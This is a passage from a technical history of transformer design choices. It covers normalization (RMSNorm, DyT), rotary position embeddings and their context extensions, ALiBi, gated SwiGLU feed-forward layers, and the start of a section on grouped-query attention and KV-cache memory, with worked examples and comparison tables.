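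DeepMind kept RMSNorm in Chinchilla in March 2022. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) names Gopher and Chinchilla as its representative examples of models with RMSNorm, which suggests that few other well-known models used it yet. Meta released LLaMA in February 2023, also with RMSNorm, which *LLaMA* (2023) credits to Zhang and Sennrich. Many developers then copied Meta's design. For example, the small model in *TinyLlama* (2024) uses the same normalization, feed-forward layer and position encoding as Llama.

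By March 2025, model families using RMSNorm included T5, LLaMA, Mistral, Qwen, InternLM and DeepSeek, according to *Transformers without Normalization* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025). RMSNorm probably became the majority choice in 2023 or early 2024. No source gives a count by year, but all five open models from 2024 compared in *Transformer++* used it.

### The models that kept layer normalization

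GPT-3 (May 2020) and PaLM (April 2022) both kept layer normalization. Timing may explain GPT-3's choice, since RMSNorm was only seven months old, and Zhang and Sennrich, like Nguyen and Salazar, had tested it in transformers only on translation. PaLM's choice is more puzzling because it came from Google, which had already trained T5 with the simplification. A plausible reason is that a laboratory with a well-programmed layer normalization would save at most a few percent of its running time by switching, and the risk of using a less familiar formula in an expensive run was hard to judge. This is an inference from the published measurements, and neither laboratory is known to have given this reason.

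Layer normalization has become rare in current language models. Sebastian Raschka lists Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek, Gemma, OLMo and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS as models that typically use RMSNorm, and names no family that still uses layer normalization. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says that all modern large language models use RMSNorm, but outsiders can't check this for models with unpublished designs. Layer normalization is still common outside language models. The standard transformers for images, speech and image generation that Zhu and colleagues tested all use it.

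The choice between layer normalization and RMSNorm may also matter less than it seems. *Enjoy Your Layer Normalization with the Computational Efficiency of RMSNorm* (2026) warns that not subtracting the mean may lose some training benefits, and proposes a way to keep them while using as little computation as RMSNorm. In a pre-norm model, the residual stream is the sum of the embeddings and every layer's output. If the embeddings have a mean of zero and the developer adjusts the weights so that each layer's output does too, the residual stream also has a mean of zero. Layer normalization then gives the same result as RMSNorm, so RMSNorm can replace it.

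### Removing normalization altogether

In a 2025 paper, Zhu and colleagues from Meta, New York University, MIT and Princeton asked whether transformers need normalization at all. They first plotted the inputs of layer normalization against its outputs in trained image and speech models. In the later layers, the points often formed an S-shaped curve. About 99 percent of them lay in the nearly straight middle part, and layer normalization squeezed the few extreme values towards the rest. For any single token the relation is a straight line, but tokens with more widely spread values have flatter lines, and together these lines form the S.

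The hyperbolic tangent function, tanh, has the same shape, so they replaced each normalization with what they call Dynamic Tanh, or DyT:

$$\text{DyT}(x) = \gamma \odot \tanh(\alpha x) + \beta$$

The model learns α, along with the scale γ and shift β. With α = 0.2 and the other two left out, the vector (1, 2, 3, 6) becomes about (0.20, 0.38, 0.54, 0.83). DyT treats each entry separately, so it does not need to compute a sum over the vector. However, it no longer cancels changes of scale, the property that Zhang and Sennrich considered essential. During training, α roughly followed the inverse of the spread of the layer's inputs, which partly compensates for this loss, but α has the same value for all tokens.

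Zhu and colleagues trained LLaMA models of 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens each. Final losses with DyT were within 0.01 of those with RMSNorm at every size, and average scores on 15 tasks were identical to three decimal places. For the 7-billion-parameter model on an Nvidia H100 chip, DyT shortened training steps by 8.2 percent and text processing by 7.8 percent. Image models trained with α but no tanh diverged, which showed that the squeezing was essential.

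The language models, however, made little progress in training until Zhu and colleagues added a learned multiplier after the embeddings. The best starting value of α also depended on the model's width and on the position in the block. For the 7-billion-parameter model it was 0.8 before attention and 0.2 elsewhere, and for the largest model it was 0.2 and 0.05. Anyone training a wider model would have to find new values, at a scale where failed experiments are expensive. The 70-billion-parameter model was also trained on only 200 billion tokens, a seventh as many as Chinchilla, which was the same size.

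Later work on DyT has had mixed results. *On the Mathematical Relationship Between Layer Normalization and Dynamic Activation Functions* (2025) derived DyT from RMSNorm and found a related function that handles outliers more like normalization does. *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers* (2025) searched for better curves and chose one based on the error function from statistics. It outperformed LayerNorm, RMSNorm and DyT on images, speech and DNA, though the paper's summary of results does not mention language. *Bounded Hyperbolic Tangent* calls DyT fragile in deep models and restores some of the statistics that DyT removed. Its method trained only 1.6 percent faster than RMSNorm.

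*Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (2026) tried phasing out normalization while training small models. When it removed the final normalization as well, the output scores grew rapidly unless an added penalty kept their scale stable.

No large language model appears to have adopted DyT or any of its successors. By October 2026 DyT had been public for 19 months, less time than passed between RMSNorm's publication and its use in Gopher, so it is too early to call DyT a failure. But developers have meanwhile added normalization in more places, including around the queries and keys, which suggests they value the stability it provides more than the few percent of running time it takes.

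## Encoding word order by rotation (rotary embeddings)

Without position information, a single attention layer computes the same set of keys and values for "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog". The 2017 transformer therefore added position-dependent sinusoids to its embeddings. Most current language models instead rotate the queries and keys by angles that depend on their positions. Su Jianlin first described this method, called rotary position embedding (RoPE), on his Chinese-language blog in 2021.

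### Absolute and relative positions

Sinusoids encode absolute positions, so the seventh token gets the same position vector in every text. BERT, GPT-2 and GPT-3 also used absolute positions, but learned the vectors in training. In an example from Su (2021), a model with 512 positions and vectors of 768 numbers needs a table of about 393,000 extra parameters. The table has no row for position 513, so the model cannot read longer texts without further training.

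In language, the distance between two words usually matters more than their place in the text. The attention score contains this distance only indirectly if positions are absolute. Write *x* for a token's content, *p* for its position vector and *M* for the product of the query and key matrices. The score between tokens *i* and *j*, before scaling, is then

$$(x_i+p_i)M(x_j+p_j)^T = x_iMx_j^T + x_iMp_j^T + p_iMx_j^T + p_iMp_j^T$$

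The first term compares contents, the last compares positions, and the middle two mix content with position. Relative schemes rewrite some of these terms so that they depend on the distance *i* − *j*. In 2018, researchers at Google dropped the query's position vector and made the key's depend only on distance, with all distances beyond a limit sharing one vector. T5 kept only the comparison of contents and added a learned number that depends on the distance. Distances from 0 to 7 each have their own number, 8 to 11 share one, 12 to 15 share the next, and the groups get wider as the distance grows.

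Relative schemes often performed better, but they can't be used with linear attention, a family of faster approximations. Su (2021) pointed out in *Transformer Upgrade Path* that these schemes work by changing the matrix of attention scores, which linear attention never computes.

### Rotating a query and a key

Su wanted relative positions from an operation that treats each token separately. Take a query *q* and a key *k* of only two numbers each, and picture them as arrows in a plane. Their dot product is the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. Now rotate the query at position *m* by the angle *m*θ, and the key at position *n* by *n*θ. The matrix for the first rotation is

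$$R_m = \begin{pmatrix}\cos\alpha & -\sin\alpha\\ \sin\alpha & \cos\alpha\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \alpha = m\theta$$

and the new score is

$$(R_m q)^T(R_n k) = q^T R_m^T R_n k = q^T R_{n-m}\,k$$

The last step holds because transposing a rotation matrix reverses the rotation, and the angles of successive rotations add, so the score depends on the two positions only through their difference.

Suppose θ is 30 degrees, and the query and key are both (1, 0). The query at position 5 turns by 150 degrees and the key at position 3 by 90, so the angle between them is 60 degrees and the score is 0.5. Moving both tokens 100 positions later turns each by another 3,000 degrees, so the angle between them and the score stay the same. Moving only the key, to position 4, reduces the angle to 30 degrees and raises the score to 0.87.

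Su arrived at rotation by working backwards. He looked for an operation *f* that satisfies

$$\langle f(q,m),\, f(k,n)\rangle = g(q,k,m-n)$$

for some function *g*, and that leaves vectors at position 0 unchanged. Treating each pair of numbers as one complex number, he found that the simplest solution keeps every vector's length the same and increases its angle by an equal step at each position. That is a rotation by *m*θ.

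In every attention layer, the model rotates only the queries and keys, so the values carry no added position signal. Because a key's rotation depends only on its own position, the model can rotate each key once, store it in the KV cache, and reuse it for all later queries.

### Many pairs at different speeds

A real query has more than two numbers, so the model splits it into pairs and rotates each pair at its own speed. For a head of *d* numbers, pair *i* turns by

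$$\theta_i = b^{-2i/d}, \qquad i = 0, 1, \dots, d/2-1$$

radians per token. Su took the base *b* = 10,000 from the 2017 sinusoids. He also tried letting the model learn the speeds, but they hardly changed in training. The score is the sum over all pairs,

$$\sum_i \lVert q_i\rVert\,\lVert k_i\rVert \cos\big(\varphi_i + (m-n)\theta_i\big)$$

where φ<sub>i</sub> is the angle between the two unrotated vectors.

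One rotation speed would not be enough to tell all distances apart. The fastest pair turns by one radian per token, or once in about 6.3 tokens. After 44 tokens it has made almost exactly seven turns, so by itself it could hardly distinguish a distance of 44 from a distance of zero. The slower pairs distinguish them, much as the hour hand of a clock distinguishes 1:15 from 2:15.

A head of 128 numbers has 64 pairs. With a base of 10,000, the slowest pair makes one turn in 2π × 10,000<sup>126/128</sup> tokens, or about 54,000, as Understanding Data's *Rotary position embeddings* also calculates. With a base of 500,000, it would take about 2.6 million tokens. The base matters for long texts because a slow pair that has turned too far gives misleading scores. If a query and key have identical contents, the slowest pair adds nothing to their score after a quarter turn and lowers it beyond that.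 The quarter turn comes at about 13,600 tokens with the smaller base and about 640,000 with the larger. *Understanding RoPE From Rotary Embeddings to Context Extension* therefore treats the base as a limit on usable context, past which a model would score random tokens above similar ones.

### From a blog post to PaLM

Su first presented the idea on 3 February 2021, at the end of a long blog post on other people's position schemes. He wrote that it seemed to work in early experiments but that he had not fully verified it. He was not a prominent researcher, and he jokes in his online profile about having published few papers at the major AI conferences. In March he named the method and released RoFormer, a Chinese language model that used it. The paper *RoFormer* (Su, Lu and colleagues, 2021) presented the method in English on 20 April.

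The first results were modest. When both models could read at most 512 tokens, RoFormer scored 68.29 percent on a Chinese test with long texts, compared with 68.10 percent for WoBERT, the model it was based on, which used absolute positions. RoFormer's score rose to 69.79 percent when it could read 1,024 tokens. Su took this as evidence that the method handles longer texts well, but he had already trained the model on texts of up to 1,536 tokens. In English, RoFormer clearly outperformed BERT on three of six datasets, according to *The What, Why, and How of Context Length Extension Techniques* (2024).

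EleutherAI, an open research group that builds language models, published more persuasive tests on the same day the RoFormer paper appeared. *Rotary Embeddings* included code and compared the method with the position schemes of GPT-3 and T5.

| Position scheme | Loss, about 125 million parameters | Loss, about 1.4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Learned absolute (GPT-3) | 2.809 | 2.240 |
| Learned relative (T5) | 2.801 | 2.223 |
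| Rotary | 2.759 | 2.173 |

The smaller models trained on about 30 billion tokens and the larger ones on about 8 billion. The larger rotary model learned roughly 30 percent faster than the one with learned absolute positions, which GPT-3 used, and 10 to 20 percent faster than the one with T5's scheme. Taken at face value, these are compute-equivalent gains of about 1.3 over learned absolute positions and 1.1 to 1.2 over T5's scheme.

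These figures come from small, short runs. By the 6*ND* estimate, training each of the larger models used about 7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than 1/8,000 of Gopher's training compute. They were trained on fewer than 6 tokens per parameter, compared with Chinchilla's 20, and an early lead can shrink later in training. The lead over learned positions was wider in the larger models, but the two tests used different texts and code, so the results don't establish whether the gain depends on scale.

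Rotation takes at least twice as long as adding position vectors, and the model has to do it in every layer. EleutherAI still measured a total slowdown of only 1 to 3 percent, because matrix multiplications take up most of the running time. In *Efficient Matrix Implementation for Rotary Position Embedding*, Chen, Yue and colleagues (2026) at Huawei and Nanyang Technological University rewrote the splitting and merging of vectors as matrix operations, which give the same result faster on the type of chip Huawei makes.

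EleutherAI's work led directly to larger models. GPT-J, an open model released in 2021, used rotary embeddings. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022) describes a 20-billion-parameter successor with nearly the same design and cites "positive prior experiences" as the reason for choosing rotation. Google's PaLM (April 2022) and Meta's LLaMA (February 2023) also used the method. *ROPE 旋轉位置編碼*, a set of online notes, lists both among its main users, along with xAI's Grok.

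Rotary embeddings were therefore published on 3 February 2021, and PaLM was the first frontier model to use them, 14 months later. The GPT-NeoX-20B paper came out in the same month as PaLM's, so counting that much smaller model would not change the date of first use. Pre-layer normalization took 20 months to go from publication to frontier use, and RMSNorm took 26. Rotary embeddings first appeared on a personal blog, but they may have reached frontier use sooner because EleutherAI's code and tests made them easy for other developers to try.

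Rotary embeddings probably became the majority choice in 2023. That September, *Physics of Language Models* (2023) replaced GPT-2's learned positions with rotary ones for its experiments, because earlier research had found relative positions much better. By 2024, all five open models in the *Transformer++* comparison used some form of rotary embedding. Raschka also lists rotary embeddings for Llama 3, Qwen3 and Gemma 3.

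### A rival for longer texts

Rotary embeddings had a competitor in ALiBi (attention with linear biases), which Press, Smith and Lewis proposed in August 2021. ALiBi adds nothing to the embeddings and rotates nothing. It subtracts a penalty from each score in proportion to distance:

$$\text{score} = \frac{q\cdot k}{\sqrt{d}} - s\,(m-n)$$

The slope *s* is fixed and differs between heads. With eight heads, the slopes are 1/2, 1/4 and so on down to 1/256.

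ALiBi was attractive because it let a model train on short texts and then process longer ones. *Position Encoding in Transformers* (2023) notes that ALiBi and T5's scheme allow this, whereas rotary embeddings and sinusoids do not. BLOOM, a large multilingual model from 2022, and MosaicML's MPT models from 2023 used ALiBi.

The same penalty makes distant text hard to use. Even in the head with the gentlest slope, it subtracts 39 from the attention score of a token 10,000 places back. If that token's content matches the query as well as a neighbouring token's, its weight is smaller by a factor of *e*³⁹, or about 10¹⁷. A model with ALiBi can keep working on a long text partly because it gives almost no weight to most of the text.

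### Stretching the rotations

Rotary models fail on longer texts because some pairs of numbers turn so slowly that the extra length rotates them to angles that never occurred in training. In a model with heads of 128 numbers, a base of 10,000 and training texts of 4,096 tokens, 46 of the 64 pairs in each head complete at least one turn within that length, so training covers all their angles. The other 18 complete less than one turn, and the slowest turns by only 27 degrees. At 16,384 tokens, that pair would reach 108 degrees.

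Position interpolation, which a team at Meta published in June 2023, divides every position by the factor by which the context is extended, here 4. Token 16,384 then gets the angles that token 4,096 had before. Every pair stays within the range of angles covered in training, but neighbouring tokens are now closer together in angle. The fastest pair, for example, turns by 14 degrees per token instead of 57. The model is therefore usually trained for a short time afterwards to adjust to the smaller angles.

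NTK-aware scaling raises the base instead. A base of about 40,900 slows the slowest pair by a factor of 4 and leaves the fastest unchanged. Pairs in between slow down by intermediate amounts, which is not always enough. A pair that made 0.87 of a turn during training would still make 1.26 turns over the longer text.

YaRN, which Peng and colleagues proposed later in 2023, fully interpolates the slow pairs, leaves the fast ones unchanged and blends the two treatments for those in between. It also adjusts the overall scale of the attention scores.

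| Method, extending from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens | Fastest pair, per token | Slowest pair, over the whole text |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 57° | 108° |
| Position interpolation | 14° | 27° |
| Higher base | 57° | 27° |
| YaRN | 57° | 27° |

Some recent open models use YaRN. According to Raschka, Olmo 3 uses it to support a context of 64,000 tokens, and Qwen3 offers it as an option that extends the context from 32,000 to 131,000 tokens.

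These methods removed much of ALiBi's advantage, since developers could train a rotary model on short texts and then extend it to longer ones with little extra compute. LLaMA's popularity probably mattered too, because developers who copied its design also got rotary embeddings. Both explanations are inferences from the timing, and neither shows that ALiBi would have produced worse models with the same compute.

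### Doubts about why rotation helps

The RoFormer paper lists "decaying inter-token dependency" among the benefits of rotation, meaning that distant tokens affect each other less. To support this, Su showed that the score cannot exceed the product of two quantities. One depends on the contents of the query and key, and the other depends only on distance and tends to shrink as distance grows.

Actual scores need not fall with distance just because the largest possible score is limited. In the earlier example with θ at 30 degrees, suppose the unrotated key points 60 degrees ahead of the query. The score is highest when the key is two tokens back, because the query has then turned 60 degrees further than the key. The same construction works with all pairs at once and for any distance, so a head can learn to attend mainly to tokens 50 or 500 places back.

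Barbero and colleagues at Google DeepMind questioned the decay explanation in 2024. According to APIYI's online reference page *Positional Encoding*, they found that models use the fast pairs to build attention patterns based on position, and the slow pairs mainly to carry meaning. The arithmetic above makes that division plausible. The slowest pair turns by at most 27 degrees over 4,096 tokens, so a matching query and key keep at least 89 percent of that pair's score at any distance in that range. Removing the rotation from the slowest pairs improved Gemma 2B, a small Google model. *Dynamic Positional Attention Modulation for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) also builds on the observation that dimensions respond differently to distance, and adjusts them separately when adapting a model to a new task.

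Some developers left part of each head unrotated before anyone offered this explanation. GPT-NeoX-20B has 96 numbers per head and rotates only the first quarter of them, or 12 pairs. MiniMax-M1 rotates half of each head, with a base of 10 million, and its developers reported that this let the model handle longer texts without performing worse. Google's Gemma 4 encodes position in only a quarter of its pairs. Raschka suspects that leaving numbers unrotated is better than rotating them to angles that didn't occur in training.

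A broader objection is that most position schemes are fixed in advance, whereas machine learning has often progressed by replacing hand-written rules with ones learned from data. Luo and Love (2025) make this point in *Giving LLMs too much RoPE*, and note that these schemes also build in the assumption that nearby words are more relevant. Su's experiment with learned speeds counts slightly against the objection, at least for the speeds, since training left them almost where he had set them.

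### Layers without positions

A decoder can represent some word order without any position scheme. The causal mask limits each token to attending to itself and earlier tokens, so later tokens attend to more of the text. If a head spreads its weight equally over these tokens, a special token at the start of the text receives a tenth of the weight at position 10 and a hundredth at position 100. Later layers can use that share as a measure of position.

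Su (2022), in *A Theoretical Defect and Countermeasure of Relative Position Encoding Transformer*, showed that nearly all relative schemes share a limitation because they act on the attention scores before the softmax. If a text repeats one token throughout, with no distinct starting token, all the values are identical. Every weighted average is then the same whatever the weights are, so the model cannot tell position 5 from position 50. Rotary embeddings have this limitation too, though real texts rarely trigger it.

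In 2023 researchers tested models with no position encoding at all, an approach known as NoPE. Raschka reports that these models lost less accuracy on longer texts than models with position schemes did. They had only about 100 million parameters, however, and read fairly short texts. Later developers have been cautious, and have removed positions from only some layers:

- **SmolLM3** (2025, 3 billion parameters) leaves out rotation in every fourth layer.
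- **Kimi Linear** (2025, 48 billion) uses no positions in its full-attention layers, which make up a quarter of the total. The other layers use a form of linear attention that processes tokens in order and so supplies the order itself. This avoids retuning the rotations for long texts, as well as a conflict between rotation and compressed keys.
- **Trinity Large** (2026, 400 billion) leaves out positions in the layers that attend to the whole text, again a quarter of the total. The others see only the nearest 4,096 tokens, so their rotations never have to cover a greater distance.

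None of the three is a frontier-scale model. Trinity Large is the biggest, but it uses only 13 billion parameters per token. To reach the 2026 threshold, it would have needed about 640 trillion training tokens, about 19 times as many as DeepSeek-V4 used.

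## Gated feed-forward layers (SwiGLU)

The feed-forward layer holds about two thirds of the parameters in a 2017-style block. For a stream of width *d*, the four attention matrices have 4*d*² parameters in total and the two feed-forward matrices have 8*d*². Most developers now use a gated version of this layer, usually SwiGLU, which multiplies two projections of the same vector.

### Multiplying two projections

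Without bias terms, which T5 omitted and which Llama also dropped from most of its layers according to Raschka, the plain feed-forward layer is

$$\text{FFN}(x) = f(xW_1)\,W_2$$

The function *f* was ReLU in 2017, and BERT, GPT-2 and GPT-3 used GELU, as *Ghost in the Kernel* (2026) recounts. Swish is a similar smooth function:

$$\text{Swish}_\beta(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-\beta z}}$$

Language models normally use β = 1, a version also called SiLU. It turns 2 into 1.76, −1 into −0.27 and −4 into −0.07. Large positive numbers therefore pass almost unchanged and large negative ones become nearly zero, much as with ReLU but without the sharp corner at zero.

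SwiGLU adds a second projection with its own matrix *V*:

$$\text{FFN}_{\text{SwiGLU}}(x) = \big(\text{Swish}(xW)\odot xV\big)\,W_2$$

The symbol ⊙ means element-by-element multiplication, so each number in *xV* has its own gate. If a number in *xV* is 3 and the matching entry of *xW* is 2, the result is Swish(2) × 3, or about 5.3. If the entry is −4 instead, the result is only about −0.2, and the gate is nearly closed. In a ReLU layer, a single projection determines both whether a number passes and how large it is.

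Other gated layers differ only in the activation function. ReGLU uses ReLU, GEGLU uses GELU, and a bilinear layer multiplies the two projections with no activation function. Swish approaches ReLU when β is very large and becomes *z*/2 when β is zero, so it covers ReGLU and, up to a factor of 1/2, the bilinear layer.

### The width rule

A gated layer has three matrices instead of two, so at the same inner width it would have 50 percent more parameters. To keep the total at 8*d*², developers reduce the inner width *w*:

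$$3dw = 8d^2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad w = \tfrac{8}{3}d$$

For a stream of 4,096 numbers, the inner width falls from 16,384 to 10,923. The amount of arithmetic stays the same too.

However, chips process matrices in fixed-size blocks, and a width such as 10,923 doesn't divide evenly into them. *The Case for Co-Designing Model Architectures with Hardware* (2024) warns that following the rule exactly can make the layer much slower, and recommends searching for a faster width nearby. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 uses 11,008, the next multiple of 256, which is one of the fastest sizes in its range. The 70-billion-parameter version uses 3.5*d* instead of 2.67*d*, so its feed-forward layers have 31 percent more parameters than under the rule.

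### From convolutions to the transformer

Gates were already common in recurrent networks when *Language Modeling with Gated Convolutional Networks* (Dauphin, Fan and colleagues, 2016) introduced the gated linear unit, or GLU. GLU multiplies one projection by the sigmoid of another, which lies between 0 and 1. The paper's models were convolutional, so each layer read a short window of neighbouring words. On a benchmark of nearly a billion words, a model with purely linear layers had a perplexity of 115 (*e* raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better). Bilinear layers reduced this to 61, and GLU reduced it by about another 20 points. In a separate comparison with 100 hours of training, GLU's perplexity was about 5 points lower than ReLU's.

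Noam Shazeer, who co-wrote the 2017 transformer paper, brought gating to the transformer's feed-forward layer in February 2020 with *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*. He compared plain and gated layers in the base version of T5, which has 12 blocks each in the encoder and decoder and a stream of 768 numbers. The plain layers had an inner width of 3,072 and the gated ones 2,048, as the width rule requires. He trained each model for 524,288 steps to fill in missing stretches of text, then trained it further on a mixture of language tasks, including the GLUE and SuperGLUE collections and the reading test SQuAD.

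| Layer | Loss | GLUE | SuperGLUE | SQuAD (exact match) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1.677 | 83.80 | 72.76 | 83.18 |
| GELU | 1.679 | 83.86 | 72.98 | 83.09 |
| Swish | 1.683 | 83.60 | 72.40 | 83.25 |
| GLU | 1.663 | 84.20 | 73.95 | 82.88 |
| Bilinear | 1.648 | 83.79 | 73.81 | 83.82 |
| ReGLU | 1.645 | 84.67 | 73.66 | 83.53 |
| SwiGLU | 1.636 | 84.36 | 74.56 | 83.42 |
| GEGLU | 1.633 | 84.12 | 73.96 | 83.55 |

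All five gated layers had a lower loss than all three plain ones. Swish without a gate was slightly worse than ReLU, so SwiGLU's advantage must come mainly from the gate. SwiGLU's loss was 0.041 below ReLU's, which lowers perplexity by about 4 percent. SwiGLU and GEGLU differed by only 0.003, which is too small to be meaningful because repeated shorter runs of these two designs varied by more.

The test scores are noisier. SwiGLU scored 0.56 points above ReLU on GLUE, 1.80 on SuperGLUE and 0.24 on SQuAD. Raffel and colleagues had measured standard deviations between runs of 0.24, 0.42 and 0.34 on the same tests, so the SQuAD difference could easily be due to chance. A different layer scored highest on each test.

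A year later, Fedus, Narang and colleagues (2021) retested the variants alongside dozens of other changes to the transformer in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* Shazeer was a co-author, so this was not an independent check. In models with 223 million parameters, SwiGLU lowered the loss from 1.838 to 1.789 at practically the same training speed, while most of the other changes did not help. SwiGLU also raised the SuperGLUE score from 71.66 with ReLU to 76.00. This gain is weak evidence for gating, because GELU without gating scored 75.79 with the same loss as ReLU, so the ReLU score was probably low.

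### No agreed explanation

Shazeer offered no explanation for these results and attributed them, "as all else, to divine benevolence". Dauphin and colleagues explained GLU's performance in terms of gradients. When a gate is open, the gradient can pass through the other projection without shrinking, whereas an older gated unit based on tanh shrinks it on every path. But they noted that ReLU also lets gradients through easily wherever it is active, so their argument explains why GLU outperforms tanh but not why it outperforms ReLU.

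Another possibility is that multiplication itself is useful. Near zero, Swish(*a*) is about *a*/2, so a gated unit with projections *a* and *b* computes roughly *ab*/2. This product is large only when both projections are large, so the layer can respond directly to two patterns occurring together. *ParGLU* (2026) suggests that this second-order structure, which SwiGLU shares with squared ReLU, may be why the two work well in combination. In Shazeer's experiments, the bilinear layer, which has the product but no Swish, achieved about 70 percent of SwiGLU's improvement over ReLU. This result fits the idea but doesn't explain why products should help language models in particular.

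### Two years to the largest models

Google used GEGLU in T5 v1.1, a revised T5, according to *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026). *LaMDA* (2022) describes a Google dialogue model that also used GEGLU. LaMDA had 137 billion parameters, and the inner width of its feed-forward layers was eight times the width of its residual stream. These layers therefore had 24*d*² parameters per block, three times as many as the width rule gives. Google trained LaMDA on 1,024 TPU v3 chips for about 58 days. If the chips ran at half their peak speed, training took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly as much as GPT-3 and more than half as much as Gopher.

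LaMDA was thus a frontier-scale run, the earliest considered here with a gated feed-forward layer. *Transformer models* (2023), a catalog, dates it to January 2022, 23 months after Shazeer's paper. SwiGLU itself first appeared in a frontier model in April 2022, with PaLM, 26 months after the paper. Meta used it in LLaMA in February 2023. Counted from the gated convolutions of December 2016, both delays exceed five years.

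Gated layers probably became the majority choice in 2023. Le Scao, Wang and colleagues wrote in *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?* (October 2022) that large models still mostly used GELU. By 2024, all five open models in the *Transformer++* comparison had gated layers.

The two-year delay was long for a change that seemed to have no drawbacks. It may have been partly because there were few chances to use it. GPT-3 appeared only three months after Shazeer's paper, probably too late to change its design, and Gopher kept GPT-2's feed-forward layer in December 2021. The gain had also been shown only in fairly small models of T5's kind, and no theory suggested that it would persist in larger ones. LaMDA and PaLM both came from Google, where Shazeer had done his tests, which may not be a coincidence. These explanations are guesses from the timing, but two teams that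 decided against SwiGLU published their reasons.

To choose a design for BLOOM, Le Scao and colleagues trained models of 1.3 billion parameters on 112 billion tokens. Across 27 tasks, SwiGLU averaged 42.95 percent and GELU 42.79. Switching the training text from one public collection to another raised the same average by 1.07 points, nearly seven times the difference between SwiGLU and GELU. They kept GELU because SwiGLU ran more slowly. They later traced most of the slowdown to SwiGLU's inner width of 5,456, which is not a multiple of 32, the number of threads the chip runs together, and then recommended SwiGLU for future models.

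The Falcon team in the United Arab Emirates decided against SwiGLU mainly because of memory. During training, the chip must store each layer's inner values for the backward pass. A plain layer widens the vector to 4*d* numbers, while a gated layer with the same number of parameters produces two vectors of 8*d*/3, or 5.33*d* in total, a third more. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023) explains that the team was training on chips with only 40 gigabytes of memory and saw no clear improvement on its tests. The team had reused GPT-3's training settings, and not adjusting them for SwiGLU might have hidden a gain.

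### Whether the choice of gate matters

| Layer | Inner computation | Models |
|---|---|---|
| GELU | GELU(*xW*₁) | BERT, GPT-3, BLOOM |
| GEGLU | GELU(*xW*) ⊙ *xV* | T5 v1.1, LaMDA, Gemma |
| SwiGLU | Swish(*xW*) ⊙ *xV* | PaLM, LLaMA, Mistral, Qwen3 |
| Squared ReLU | max(0, *xW*₁)² | Nemotron-3 |

Google's Gemma models, which use GELU instead of Swish in the gate, are the best-known exception to SwiGLU, but Shazeer's tests gave no reason to prefer either function. Later experiments also found small differences between gates. *Masked Gated Linear Unit* (2025) compared three functions in a more compact gated layer. Models learned fastest with Swish, slightly slower with GELU, and somewhat slower with ReLU. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) tested a gate that, unlike Swish, does not keep growing for large positive inputs. In models with 9 million parameters, its loss was 0.11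 percent lower than SwiGLU's on average over three seeds, and with 30 million parameters the two training curves were almost identical. Tests on models this small would miss a difference that appears only at scale.

Nvidia's Nemotron-3 models are a more interesting exception because squared ReLU has no gate at all. Loshchilov and Ginsburg (2026), in *Training nGPT*, compared it with SwiGLU at six sizes, keeping parameters and arithmetic equal. SwiGLU had the lower loss every time:

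| Total parameters | SwiGLU's advantage in training loss | In validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.42% | 0.38% |
| 2 billion | 0.63% | 0.64% |
| 4 billion | 0.50% | 0.49% |
| 7 billion | 0.69% | 0.65% |
| 14 billion | 0.92% | 0.94% |
| 30 billion | 0.99% | 0.82% |

SwiGLU ran up to 5 percent slower, but Loshchilov and Ginsburg estimate that at the largest size it still speeds up training by 15 to 20 percent overall. They recommend it as the default for their design, although both work at Nvidia, whose own models use squared ReLU. The advantage might differ in an ordinary transformer, because their design constrains the weights and the stream to a fixed length and combines attention with another type of layer, Mamba-2. The largest run used about 2 × 10²² FLOP by the 6*ND* estimate, around 1/2,600 of the 2026 threshold for frontier scale.

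*ParGLU* reports the opposite ranking in a much smaller model with 75 million parameters, where squared ReLU had a loss of 3.048 and SwiGLU 3.064. Each result comes from a single run, so the difference could be chance. It could also be that the gate's advantage appears only in larger models. A layer with three quarters of its parameters in SwiGLU and one quarter in squared ReLU had a lower loss than either, at 3.019.

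The product can also cause problems when its inputs are large. If both projections of a SwiGLU unit reach 100, the unit outputs about 10,000, whereas a ReLU unit with an input of 100 outputs 100. *PowLU* (2026) proposes a different function to make training more stable, and compares it with standard and clipped SwiGLU in models of up to 124 billion parameters.

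## Sharing keys and values between heads (grouped-query attention)

In grouped-query attention, several attention heads share one set of keys and values. This makes the trained model much more efficient to run, while leaving its quality and training compute almost unchanged.

### Reading the cache for every token

A language model handles a request in two phases, called prefill and decode in *Efficiently Scaling Transformer Inference* (Pope, Douglas and colleagues, 2022). The model processes the whole prompt in one parallel pass during prefill, then generates the answer one token at a time during decode. Generating each new token requires the keys and values of all earlier tokens (*Tensor Methods for Language Models*, 2026), and the system reads these from the KV cache instead of recomputing them.

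This saves arithmetic, but for every new token the chip has to load the model's weights and the whole cache from memory. Google's TPU v4, the chip in Pope and colleagues' tests, can perform 275 trillion operations a second but load only 1.2 trillion bytes, so it has to perform about 230 operations per byte loaded to keep its arithmetic units busy. In full multi-head attention, each cached number is used in one multiplication and one addition per new token. At two bytes per number, that is one operation per byte, so the arithmetic units are idle more than 99 percent of the time during attention.

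For the weights, there is a way around this. A system can write answers for many users at once, in a batch, and use each weight it loads for every text in the batch. Batching does not help with the cache, because each text has its own keys and values. The size of the cache in bytes is

$$2 \times \text{layers} \times \text{key-value heads} \times \text{head size} \times \text{tokens} \times \text{bytes per number}$$

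where the 2 counts keys and values separately. Take a model with 70 billion parameters, 80 layers, 64 heads of 128 numbers each, and two bytes per number:

| Text in the cache | 64 key-value heads (full attention) | 8 key-value heads |
|---|---|---|
| One token | 2.6 MB | 0.33 MB |
| 4,096 tokens | 10.7 GB | 1.3 GB |
| 64 texts of 4,096 tokens | 687 GB | 86 GB |
| One text of 131,072 tokens | 344 GB | 43 GB |

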